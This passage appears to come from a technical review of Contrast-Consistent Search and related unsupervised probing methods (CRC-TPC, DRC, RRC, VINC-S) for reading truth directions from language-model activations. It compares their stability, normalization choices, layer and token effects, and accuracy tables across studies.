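2. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters. Each cluster must contain at least five pairs.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" texts and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" texts.
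4. Train the probe on the result.

In the random-word test, some CCS probes combined the planted word with the answer. Ordinary mean subtraction does not remove this combination because it averages zero over the whole dataset. Within the "Banana" cluster, the combination adds the same amount to every "positive" text, so subtracting the cluster mean removes it.

Cluster normalization does not remove a feature that combines the planted word with truth. Such a feature separates true from false texts within each cluster, but with opposite signs in the two clusters. A probe that used this feature could classify nearly all "Banana" reviews correctly and nearly all "Shed" reviews incorrectly, with an overall accuracy of 50%.

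The table gives average accuracies in percent for Mistral 7B. CommonClaim has no planted feature, only three versions of the instructions.

| Test | CCS, ordinary | CCS, by cluster | CRC-TPC, ordinary | CRC-TPC, by cluster | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb with random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| IMDb with explicit opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
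| CommonClaim, literal instructions | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

CCS improved by more than 20 points in both tests with a planted feature and hardly changed on CommonClaim. CRC-TPC also improved on random words. It has no random starting vector, so normalization alone must have changed which direction varied most. Results on five other models were broadly similar, but cluster normalization made the probes worse in the explicit-opinion test with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

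The test questions received only ordinary normalization, because new data might not fit the clusters found in training. This left the planted feature in the test data, so a probe could succeed only if its direction was largely insensitive to that feature.

The method's effect on the spread between runs is less clear. Laurito and colleagues plot the results of 50 probes per setting but give no standard deviations. With ordinary normalization, all the random-word probes were close to chance on sentiment, so if the method improved only some of them, it increased the spread as well as the average. On CommonClaim, the plain prompt gave a slightly larger spread both before and after clustering.

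The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. This could fail if the language model computes the answer before the last word, since the activations for both texts would then contain it. The clustering might put the "Yes" questions in one cluster and the "No" questions in another, and subtracting the cluster means would remove the truth signal. Laurito and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more study. Very small clusters carry a similar risk, because five random questions all have the same answer about 6% of the time if both answers are equally common.

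### Unequal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers

Mean subtraction has the same weakness on a whole dataset if one answer is correct more often than the other. Suppose truth adds t to the score of a true text and subtracts t from that of a false one, and "Yes" is correct for a share q of the questions. The mean contribution to the "Yes" texts is then

qt − (1 − q)t = (2q − 1)t

Suppose the truth signal is t for true texts and −t for false ones, and a fraction q of the answers are "Yes". Subtracting the mean of the "Yes" texts leaves 2(1 − q)t for the true "Yes" texts and −2qt for the false ones. Once the "No" texts are normalized with their own mean, each has the opposite value to the "Yes" text for the same question. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", the size of the signal shrinks from t to 0.2t on those questions and grows to 1.8t on the rest.

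The accuracies in the table are for scores that also vary randomly between questions, with a standard deviation of t/2. The losses are for a probe of length 4 with t = 1 and no random variation.

| Share of "Yes" answers | Signal on "Yes" questions | Signal on "No" questions | Accuracy | Loss of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0t | 1.0t | 98% | 0.0003 |
| 70% | 0.6t | 1.4t | 92% | 0.005 |
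| 80% | 0.4t | 1.6t | 83% | 0.023 |
| 90% | 0.2t | 1.8t | 69% | 0.087 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 50% | 0.25 |

Nearly all the errors fall on questions with the more common answer. When 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", the probe scores 69%, while always answering "Yes" would score 90%.

Imbalance can also change which run the ten-run rule selects. For example, a probe that follows an unrelated, evenly balanced feature with 0.7 times the strength of truth would have a loss of 0.003, whatever the share of "Yes" answers. The truth probe would have a lower loss than this on balanced data but a higher one with 70% "Yes" answers, in which case the rule would discard the runs whose probes follow truth.

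*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tests the effect on real data. The researchers took models and datasets from the original CCS study and removed questions with one of the two answers until they reached a chosen imbalance. On IMDb, accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, the decline was smaller and became considerable only at 10/90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust, possibly because truth is so prominent in them that even a much weaker signal is enough.

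The post doesn't report the spread between runs, so the lower accuracy could mean that every run got somewhat worse or that more runs failed completely.

Some proposed uses of CCS are likely to involve heavily imbalanced datasets. The post gives the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should almost always be "no". Balancing such a dataset requires knowing the answers, but CCS is meant to work without them.

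### Answer token or final period

Schouten and Bloem trained probes on two tokens of the same texts, the answer and the period after it, using the same layer and 30 starting vectors each time. The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation in percent.

| Dataset | Answer token | Final period | Change in mean | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 | −9 | 0 |
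| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IMDb | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 | 0 | +7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 | +3 | +6 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 | +14 | −8 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 | −11 | −4 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 | 0 | +1 |

Neither token gives steadier results on every dataset. Moving to the period makes the SNLI runs more alike and the EntailmentBank runs less alike, although average accuracy rises on both. On comparisons, accuracy falls by nine points but the spread doesn't increase, so all the runs get worse together. On COPA, the spread shrinks, but every run now fails.

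On SNLI, the median run barely changes, from 86% on the answer token to 85% on the period, but the worst run improves from 49% to 81%. The mean is higher on the period because no runs fail there. This is very unlikely to be chance, because if half of the runs failed on the period too, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be about one in a billion.

On EntailmentBank, successful runs do better on the period than on the answer token, with medians of 93% and 86%. The increase in spread is uncertain because the published figures for the answer token are inconsistent.

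Using the period can also make truth less prominent without making CCS less stable. On Amazon's answer token, the direction along which paired activations differ most separates the two kinds of review with 94% accuracy. On the period, the most variable direction there scores 53%, and the second most variable scores 92%. All 30 CCS runs still reach 92% or 93% on the period, so runs do not always follow a more variable direction instead of truth. Such a direction may vary a lot within pairs without giving the two texts opposite scores, and the consistency loss then penalizes it.

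Burns and colleagues moved the answer further from the token by putting the word "positive" or "negative" before an Amazon review and still using the activation of the last token, after the whole review. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy with DeBERTa, compared with about 94% in the main experiments. They also used a version of DeBERTa without its usual additional training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance, but it does show that the probe can work without the activation of the answer word itself.

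Sadiekh and colleagues used the first token for encoder-only models and the last token for models that generate text. Results varied less for the encoders, while median accuracies differed by only about one percentage point. Either token position or model type could explain the difference in variation. The variation was across layers and models rather than seeds.

### Middle layers and last layers

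Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default but also trained CCS on every second layer of their six models, averaging accuracy over the datasets. For T5 and UnifiedQA, middle layers gave better results than final layers. They take this as evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output, since the layers closest to the output should otherwise work best.

Roger found a related effect in GPT-J. When he added a distracting suffix to the texts, CCS did better eight layers before the end than at the last layer. A plausible reason is that the last layers mostly serve to predict the next word, which after such a suffix may have little to do with the answer to the question.

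Farquhar and colleagues found less sensitivity to the layer. They tested different layers of Chinchilla, which has 80, and concluded that layer 30 was often a good choice but that the results did not depend much on the layer. When they repeated the sweep with Alice's opinion stated once in the prompt, probes at every layer tended to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, so choosing another layer would not have solved that problem.

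Laurito and colleagues compared layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each of six models, as well as the last layer. Cluster normalization improved average accuracy at all four depths when the prompt contained random words. They used the three-quarter point for their main results because preliminary tests had given higher accuracy between 50% and 90% of the way through.

Sadiekh and colleagues trained their probes for harmful and safe statements at every layer. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, average accuracy was above 62.5% at 52.4% of the layers and at least 75% at 28% of them. In smaller models, these shares were 19% and 1.6%. A randomly chosen layer would therefore usually give a poor probe on this task, even in the larger models.

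These shares depend on both the quality of a layer and the reliability of training, because each accuracy is an average over ten runs. A layer where four runs reach 90% and six score 50% would miss the 75% threshold, even though its activations support a good probe.

The studies trained several probes at each layer, but they did not use them to measure how stability changes with depth.

| Study | Layers | Runs at each layer | What it reports by layer |
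|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Every second layer of six models | Ten, keeping the lowest loss | Accuracy averaged over datasets |
| Farquhar and colleagues | A sweep through Chinchilla | 50 | Accuracy, with no figures for spread |
| Laurito and colleagues | Four depths in six models | 50 | Mostly mean accuracy |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | Every layer of 16 models | Ten, averaged | Accuracy, with no spread between runs |
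| Schouten and Bloem | Layer 16 of Llama 2 7B | 30 | Mean and spread, at this layer only |

The large spread on SNLI could be specific to layer 16. Repeating the 30 runs at each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers would require only 960 short training runs per dataset and token, and would show whether failed runs are less common at the layers with the highest average accuracy.

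## Comparison with clustering and closed-form methods

Several other methods use the same contrast pairs as CCS, and some of them calculate a direction instead of searching for one from a random start. This removes the disagreement between runs but does not guarantee that the direction is right.

### Splitting along the direction of greatest variance

Burns and colleagues proposed contrastive representation clustering (CRC) alongside CCS. The two texts in a contrast pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so the difference between their activations should mostly reflect truth. CRC sorts the questions into two groups using only these differences. The version called CRC-TPC has four steps:

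1. Normalize the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, as CCS does.
2. For each question, calculate the difference d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻).
3. Find the top principal component, which is the direction w of length one along which the scores w · d vary most.
4. Put the questions with a positive score in one group and the rest in the other.

Step 3 can be solved directly. The variance of the scores is wᵀSw, where S is the covariance matrix of the differences. The w that maximizes it is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. An exact solver returns the same direction every time, apart from its sign.

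In the earlier two-coordinate example, where feature v has half the strength of u, about 30% of CCS runs sort the questions by v. CRC-TPC always sorts by u, because the differences have four times as much variance along u as along v. This is an improvement if u is truth, but if v is truth, CRC-TPC never finds it, while CCS does in about 30% of runs.

If u and v are equally strong, the differences vary equally in every direction, and CRC-TPC has no unique answer. Small chance differences in which questions are sampled then determine the direction, which may mix both features. Repeating CRC-TPC on fresh samples would measure this effect, but Burns and colleagues report such resampling only for CCS.

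### Bimodal search and k-means also start at random

Burns and colleagues also tried a criterion that ignores how far a network stretches each direction. Their bimodal salience search looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero. It minimizes

(variance of the negative scores + variance of the other scores) / variance of all scores

Scores of −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 give a ratio of 0.02 / 1.01, or about 0.02. Scores that follow a bell curve centered on zero give about 0.73.

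The search begins with a random direction of length one. An optimizer then adjusts it for 20 epochs, rescaling it to length one after each step. Burns and colleagues repeat this 20 times and keep the direction with the lowest ratio. Like CCS, the method uses random initialization, but with twice as many restarts.

With few questions, the ratio also leaves as much undetermined as the CCS loss does. Suppose 600 differences sum to zero and have no other linear dependence. If the activations have at least 599 dimensions, then for any split of the questions into two nonempty groups, some direction gives all questions in one group the same score and all questions in the other a different score, which makes the ratio zero. CRC-TPC is not underdetermined in this way, because it favors large differences and a direction of length one cannot magnify small ones.

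Farquhar and colleagues also applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the differences. It begins with two random centers, assigns each difference to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Different starting centers can lead to different groups.

| Method | What it looks for | Random element |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Consistent and confident probabilities | Starting vector |
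| CRC-TPC | The largest variance of the differences | None with an exact solver |
| Bimodal search | Two tight clusters of scores | Starting direction |
| k-means | Two groups of similar differences | Starting centers |

In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, k-means and CRC-TPC varied less between seeds than CCS, but a software default may partly explain the k-means result. The researchers used scikit-learn, whose k-means function by default runs from ten random starts and keeps the tightest grouping. If they left this setting unchanged, each k-means result was the best of ten runs, while each CCS result came from a single run.

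Their version of CRC-TPC was not strictly deterministic either, because they chose a solver that uses random numbers to approximate the principal components. The error should be negligible if the data vary clearly more along one direction than along any other.

### How much accuracy the simpler methods lose

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with both versions of CRC. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over prompts and datasets. The mean excludes T0, a model already trained on nine of the ten datasets.

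| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of these five | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| CRC-TPC | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |

Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons, who concluded from such figures that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance and that the CCS loss adds little. Emmons put the simpler methods at roughly 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy, and the table gives between 98% and 99%. These ratios make the methods look closer than they are, since random guessing would already reach 70% of CCS's accuracy. The simpler methods achieve about 95% of CCS's improvement over the 50% expected by chance, which still supports Emmons's conclusion.

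CRC-TPC and bimodal search also resist misleading prompts, as CCS does. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers to other questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CRC-TPC's accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%, and bimodal search's rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, close to CCS's 83.8%.

The main exception is T0, where CRC-TPC is 12 points less accurate than CCS. Including T0 would widen the mean gap from 1.1 points to 2.9. Bimodal search does well on T0, so the contrast-pair differences contain a good split, but the direction of greatest variance often misses it.

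CRC-TPC is also more sensitive to prompt wording than bimodal search or CCS. Its standard deviation across prompts averages 4.1 points, compared with 3.7 for bimodal search and 3.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. A plain prompt gave lower accuracy than prompts asking for careful, literal answers, and the drop was largest for CRC-TPC and k-means. A method that gives identical results for every seed can therefore still give different answers when the prompt is reworded.

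The choice of layer can favor one method over another. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues used both CCS and CRC-TPC, and took all activations from the layer where CCS worked best on their unmodified data. CRC-TPC might have done better at another layer.

### Do CCS and CRC-TPC give the same answers?

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer. They averaged this agreement rate over ten CCS seeds and compared it with the rate expected if the two methods made independent errors. For example, methods with 80% and 90% accuracy would then agree on 74% of questions, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The actual agreement was higher than the expected rate in every case they tested.

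They take this as further evidence that the consistency requirement contributes little, since CRC-TPC does not impose one explicitly. However, the comparison is lenient, because questions that are hard for any probe also produce shared errors. Averaging over seeds can also hide a split between two groups of runs. If half of the CCS runs agreed with CRC-TPC on 95% of questions and the other half on 55%, the average would be 75%, slightly above the 74% in the example.

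In experiments with planted features, CRC-TPC and k-means sometimes agreed with CCS and sometimes did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added random words to IMDb prompts, both methods on Chinchilla followed the planted word and were at chance on sentiment. In the test with Alice's implied opinion, where CCS runs disagreed with one another, CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the correct topic on company texts. A plot of the activations still showed four groups, which a probe could divide either by topic or by Alice's opinion. The stable result from these two methods may therefore depend on which division happened to have the larger variance.

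### Measuring consistency relative to variance

CRC-TPC gives a high score to any direction along which the differences are large, even if the two texts in a pair do not fall on opposite sides of zero. Schouten and Bloem looked for a criterion that favors opposite scores and still has a direct solution. Since a probe is trivially consistent along a direction where the activations hardly vary, they measure consistency relative to the variance along that direction.

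For a direction w of length one, let aᵢ = w · φ̃(xᵢ⁺) and bᵢ = w · φ̃(xᵢ⁻) be the scores of the two texts for question i. As in the earlier variance formula, the squared differences between paired scores add up to

Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² = Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) − 2Σaᵢbᵢ

The first term on the right is the total squared score of all the texts, which measures how much the activations vary along w. Subtracting it leaves

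−2Σaᵢbᵢ

This quantity is large when paired texts have scores of opposite sign that are far from zero. The same calculation works with the sums aᵢ + bᵢ, which a consistent probe should keep small. It then gives +2Σaᵢbᵢ, and minimizing this yields the same direction.

To find the direction, write the normalized "Yes" activations as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the "No" activations as the rows of X⁻. The scores aᵢ are then the entries of X⁺w, and the bᵢ are those of X⁻w, so

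−2Σaᵢbᵢ = wᵀMw, with M = −[(X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺]

M is symmetric, so the best w of length one is its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ:

Mw = λw

Schouten and Bloem call this method difference-relative contrast (DRC). Their second method, ratio-relative contrast (RRC), divides instead of subtracting:

Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = 1 − 2Σaᵢbᵢ / Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

The ratio is 0 if the two texts in every pair have the same score and 2 if their scores are exact opposites. Maximizing it gives a generalized eigenproblem, which has a matrix on both sides:

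DᵀDw = λXᵀXw

Here D is X⁺ − X⁻, and X contains all the rows of X⁺ and X⁻.

The next table applies the three criteria to invented directions. Strength is the mean squared score of a text, and correlation is between the two scores in a pair. The CRC-TPC and DRC values are averages per pair.

| Direction | Strength | Correlation | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and mostly opposite | 1 | −0.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
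| Strong but not opposite | 4 | +0.4 | 4.8 | −3.2 | 0.6 |
| Faint but exactly opposite | 0.01 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

CRC-TPC chooses the strong direction, even though paired texts tend to fall on the same side of zero along it. DRC chooses the clear direction, and RRC chooses the faint one, which could be an accident of the sample, especially if there are few questions. If the activations have enough dimensions for a linear probe to fit any split, as in the earlier calculation, any split can also reach the maximum ratio of 2. RRC therefore needs many examples or some further restriction.

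Other approaches lead to similar criteria. Schouten and Bloem show that DRC also follows from requiring paired activations to be mirror images across a plane, if the errors are squared. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* introduces a loss built from the same sums and differences and reports that one setting of it produces probe weights very similar to those of CCS. This similarity fits the view that CCS balances small sums against large differences.

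Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to distinguish between the direction that best separates true texts from false ones and the direction along which one would move an activation to turn "true" into "false". These directions can differ if truth overlaps with other features. Because the sums and the differences lead to the same eigenvectors, neither DRC nor RRC can tell the two apart.

### Accuracy without a random start

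Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on the datasets and activations they had used for their 30 CCS runs. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Dataset and token | CCS worst / median / best | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, period | 92 / 92 / 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Cities, period | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon, period | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
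| IMDb, answer | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank, period | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| SNLI, period | 81 / 85 / 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA, answer | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, period | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

Where all CCS runs reach about the same accuracy, DRC and RRC come within two points of it. Where the runs differ, both methods score between the worst and best runs. They avoid the failures but often do worse than a typical successful run. On EntailmentBank's period token, DRC reaches 89% and the median CCS run 93%, but failed runs lower the CCS mean to 82%. DRC is therefore a better choice in this case than a single CCS run. Training many CCS runs and selecting the good ones would be better still, if low loss reliably indicated high accuracy.

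On SNLI's answer token, DRC is nine points more accurate than RRC. Neither method uses a random start, and the two have nearly the same motivation, so the choice of criterion can matter even when results don't depend on a seed. The eigenvalues can help explain why a dataset is difficult, but on COPA and RTE neither method is much better than guessing.

### Repeatable but wrong

CRC-TPC's results for the period token show that a repeatable method can be inaccurate every time. Its accuracy on cities is 51%, and repeating an exact calculation would not change that. On the same activations, all 30 CCS runs reach at least 98%, despite their random starts.

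The information CRC-TPC misses is in other leading principal components of the differences. This table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each of the top five components.

| Dataset, period token | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 55 |
| Cities | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 59 |
| Amazon | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 50 |

On cities and Amazon, the second component separates true from false texts well, and on comparisons the fourth does. CRC-TPC always uses the first component, and finding the better one by its accuracy requires labels. DRC uses the same contrast pairs and scores between 93% and 99% on these three datasets.

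These results support only a narrower version of Emmons's argument. On the answer token, CRC-TPC matches CCS to within about a point on all five datasets where CCS is clearly stable. Burns and colleagues also mostly used prompts that ended with the answer, so the small gap they found between the two methods fits this pattern. On the period token, the contrast pairs alone are not enough. The method must also check that paired texts have opposite scores, but this does not require the CCS loss or gradient descent.

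*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* extends its warning about unequal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers to other unsupervised methods that use contrast pairs. A short calculation shows why it applies to CRC-TPC. If a share q of the answers are "Yes", subtracting the group means multiplies the variance along the truth direction by 4q(1 − q). At 90% "Yes", only 36% of the variance remains. The unrelated feature from the earlier example, with 0.7 times the strength of truth, has 49% of truth's original variance, so it has the larger variance once more than about 86% of the answers are "Yes". CRC-TPC then switches completely from truth to the unrelated feature, and the researcher sees no spread between seeds that would reveal the switch.

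### VINC-S

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, developed another method with a direct solution, partly to make CCS more robust. VINC-S, published in 2024, stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It combines four aims:

- variance: the scores of different statements should differ widely
- invariance: paraphrases of the same statement should have similar scores
- negative covariance: a statement and its negation should have opposite scores
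- supervision: where labels exist, the average scores of true and false statements should be far apart

Each aim corresponds to a matrix. VINC-S adds the matrices with chosen weights and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the best direction for that combination. VINC-S reduces to CRC-TPC if it weights variance and negative covariance equally and drops the other two terms. If it keeps only negative covariance, it has the same criterion as DRC, apart from differences in how the two methods prepare the activations.

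EleutherAI suggests computing the eigenvector with Lanczos iteration, which often starts from a random vector. This does not reintroduce the instability of CCS, because almost every starting vector leads to the same eigenvector if the largest eigenvalue is distinct. The eigenvector's sign remains arbitrary, and EleutherAI chooses it using labeled examples.

The experiments used language models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, with one style of paraphrase, the best versions of VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648. A probe based only on the difference between the labeled means reached 0.63, and CRC-TPC reached 0.611. EleutherAI considers the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

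The variance term improved results in these tests, while the negative-covariance term worsened them when averaged over all layers. This seems to conflict with Schouten and Bloem's view that CCS's preference for high-variance directions is a flaw. But the effects were small, and EleutherAI tested transfer to untruthful contexts and harder questions, while Schouten and Bloem used one layer and tested probes on the datasets they had trained them on. It remains unclear whether removing the preference for variance helps a probe outside its training data.

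EleutherAI says that CCS can vary greatly between runs and may need many trials, but does not compare seeds. These tests also left out CCS, so the results do not show how much replacing it with VINC-S would raise or lower accuracy.

### CCS-Lib

*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that includes the original CCS, a modified version, probes trained with labels, and VINC, which is VINC-S without the supervision term. VINC is the default and trains faster than CCS.

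The modified CCS replaces the usual optimizer with L-BFGS, which uses earlier steps to estimate the curvature of the loss. This speeds up training and might reduce the number of runs that stop before converging. But different starting points can still lead L-BFGS to different minima if the loss has several.

The modified version also handles sign flips with Platt scaling, which multiplies a probe's scores by one learned number and adds another. A negative multiplier reverses the probe. Platt scaling normally learns these numbers from labeled examples, which makes the probe partly supervised. The article on CCS-Lib reports no accuracies for different seeds, so the effect of L-BFGS on the spread between runs is unknown.

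## Whether the data or the optimizer causes the disagreement

Competing features and incomplete optimization could each explain why CCS runs disagree. So could memorization, if each run learns its own arbitrary sorting of the training questions. The three explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | How the runs group | Training loss | Effect of more training steps | Effect of more questions |
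|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several real features | A few sets of answers recur, each following a feature one could name | Low in every group | None | The groups remain |
| Incomplete optimization | Runs scatter | Higher in the worse runs | The worse runs improve | Little change |
| Memorized questions | Runs scatter | Low in all runs | None | Runs become more alike |

If incomplete optimization is the cause, using a better optimizer should also reduce the disagreement between runs, as should rescaling the activations so that the optimizer can make progress in every direction. Changing the optimizer is the cleaner test, because rescaling can change which feature is strongest.

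No published study appears to have trained failed CCS runs for longer or compared their losses with those of successful runs. The available evidence is less direct and comes from changing the loss function, examining the activations and testing probes on new questions.

### What the confidence loss does

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text. Schouten and Bloem tested whether the loss has any other role. A linear probe without a bias outputs 0.5 for every training text if its weight vector has zero length or points in a direction in which the training activations have no component. They prevented the first by fixing the vector's length at one and the second by removing all such directions. If the confidence loss had no other role, the consistency loss should then work by itself.

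It did not. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained only for consistency, in percent, as a mean and standard deviation.

| Dataset | No change | Fixed length | Empty dimensions removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 66 ± 11 | 62 ± 9 | 65 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| Translations | 64 ± 13 | 66 ± 12 | 65 ± 14 | 74 ± 14 |
| Cities | 70 ± 14 | 72 ± 13 | 77 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
| Amazon | 67 ± 9 | 65 ± 11 | 72 ± 13 | 64 ± 9 |
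| IMDb | 60 ± 6 | 61 ± 7 | 63 ± 9 | 58 ± 7 |

Accuracy averaged over the five datasets is 65% without the changes and 64% with both. Probes trained only for confidence reach 81% to 100% on the same data.

In an invented example, the two texts in a contrast pair score +3 and −2 along a strong truth direction. Both score +0.1 along a faint, irrelevant direction, so a probe along that direction leans toward calling both true.

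| Direction | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Symmetric confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong truth direction | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Faint irrelevant direction | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.002 | 0.226 | 0.228 |

The low-variance direction has the lower consistency loss, even though it gives contradictory answers for a statement and its negation. Its scores are so small that both probabilities stay near 0.5 and so nearly sum to one. Removing the dimensions with no variance doesn't help, because many of the remaining directions have very little variance.

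The confidence loss reverses the ranking. It is low only if the scores are far from zero. With a weight vector of fixed length, that requires a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The loss favors such directions equally whether the prominent feature is truth or something else.

Probes trained only for consistency can differ from run to run even if the data has no separate features and the optimizer does not stop early, because many faint directions have almost the same loss. The confidence loss may be less effective at preventing this on SNLI or RTE if truth is not prominent there.

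### An alternative loss without separate minima

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* replaces the probabilities with a simpler trade-off. For a direction of length one, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of the two texts in pair i. The midpoint-displacement loss is

λ × average of (aᵢ + bᵢ)² − (1 − λ) × average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The first part of the loss penalizes pairs whose scores do not cancel, and the second rewards pairs whose scores are far apart. At λ = 0, the loss depends only on the differences, as in CRC-TPC. At λ = 0.5, minimizing the loss gives the same direction as DRC.

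The researchers searched for the λ that gave the directions most similar to those of 20 CCS probes. The best λ was between 0.90 and 0.99 for every combination of model and dataset. With these values, the cosine similarity to the CCS probes averaged 0.63, compared with 0.78 among the CCS probes. At λ = 0.98, the loss weights the sums 49 times as heavily as the differences.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the confidence loss matters most. A likely reason is that ordinary CCS can lengthen its weight vector. A long vector gives confident probabilities even along a direction with fairly low variance, which weakens the preference for high-variance directions. It also increases the penalty for inconsistency, since the consistency loss is close to 1 when the probe confidently labels both statements in a pair "true".

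The midpoint-displacement loss could help separate the explanations because it has only one minimum, apart from the sign, provided that no two directions tie for the lowest loss. At any other point where the slope is zero, tilting the probe slightly toward the best direction lowers the loss. If runs with this loss still disagreed after their signs were aligned, they would not have finished training. If they agreed on SNLI while CCS runs still disagreed, separate minima in the CCS loss would be the more likely cause. The researchers trained ten probes for each final setting but kept only the one with the lowest loss and did not report the spread across the ten.

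They also found cases where CCS runs resemble one another but miss an accurate direction. The top principal component in the table is computed from the differences between paired activations.

| Dataset and model | CCS accuracy | Similarity among CCS probes | Accuracy of top component | Its similarity to CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, UnifiedQA encoder | 52% | 0.81 | 78% | 0.02 |
| BoolQ, DeBERTa | 66% | 0.78 | 81% | 0.04 |
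| AG News, DeBERTa | 50% | 0.70 | 83% | 0.01 |

Random optimization failures would not normally produce such similar probes, so the CCS loss seems to favor another direction, almost perpendicular to the accurate one. On BoolQ, the probe for UnifiedQA's encoder is confident but 52% accurate, while the probe for the decoder gives probabilities close to 0.5 but is 98% accurate. The encoder probe therefore appears to have successfully learned something other than truth, though nobody has identified what.

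For GPT-Neo on Amazon reviews, by contrast, the similarity among CCS probes is only 0.30 and their accuracy is 60%, although a probe trained with labels reaches 88%. One would expect such scattered directions from incomplete optimization or memorization.

### Eigenvalues and unstable datasets

Schouten and Bloem's DRC method gives a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the texts in each pair have opposite scores along it. If a dataset isolates a single feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the others.

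Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest eigenvalues for each of their nine datasets, using the answer token. On Amazon, the first eigenvalue clearly stands out. On COPA, the first two do, and on SNLI the values are spread more evenly. The values were consistently more spread out on datasets where CCS was less reliable. They conclude that datasets that fail to isolate one contrasting feature can explain the unstable results.

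The match between instability and diffuse spectra is unlikely to be due to chance. Judging by the cited accuracy ranges, SNLI, COPA and RTE are the three clearly unstable datasets for this token. If stability were unrelated to the spectra, there would be a 1 in 84 chance that these three also had the most diffuse spectra.

But the match could have a common cause. If the language model represents the correct answer only weakly, no eigenvalue stands out, and CCS is also less likely to find truth, whether or not another feature competes with it. All the results come from one layer of one model, and the comparison relies on how diffuse the plots look, not on a numerical measure.

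A comparison within one dataset would avoid some of these problems. On SNLI, the worst of 30 runs scores 49% with the answer token and 81% with the period. If competing features cause the failures, the spectrum should be less diffuse for the period than for the answer token, but Schouten and Bloem don't show the period's spectrum.

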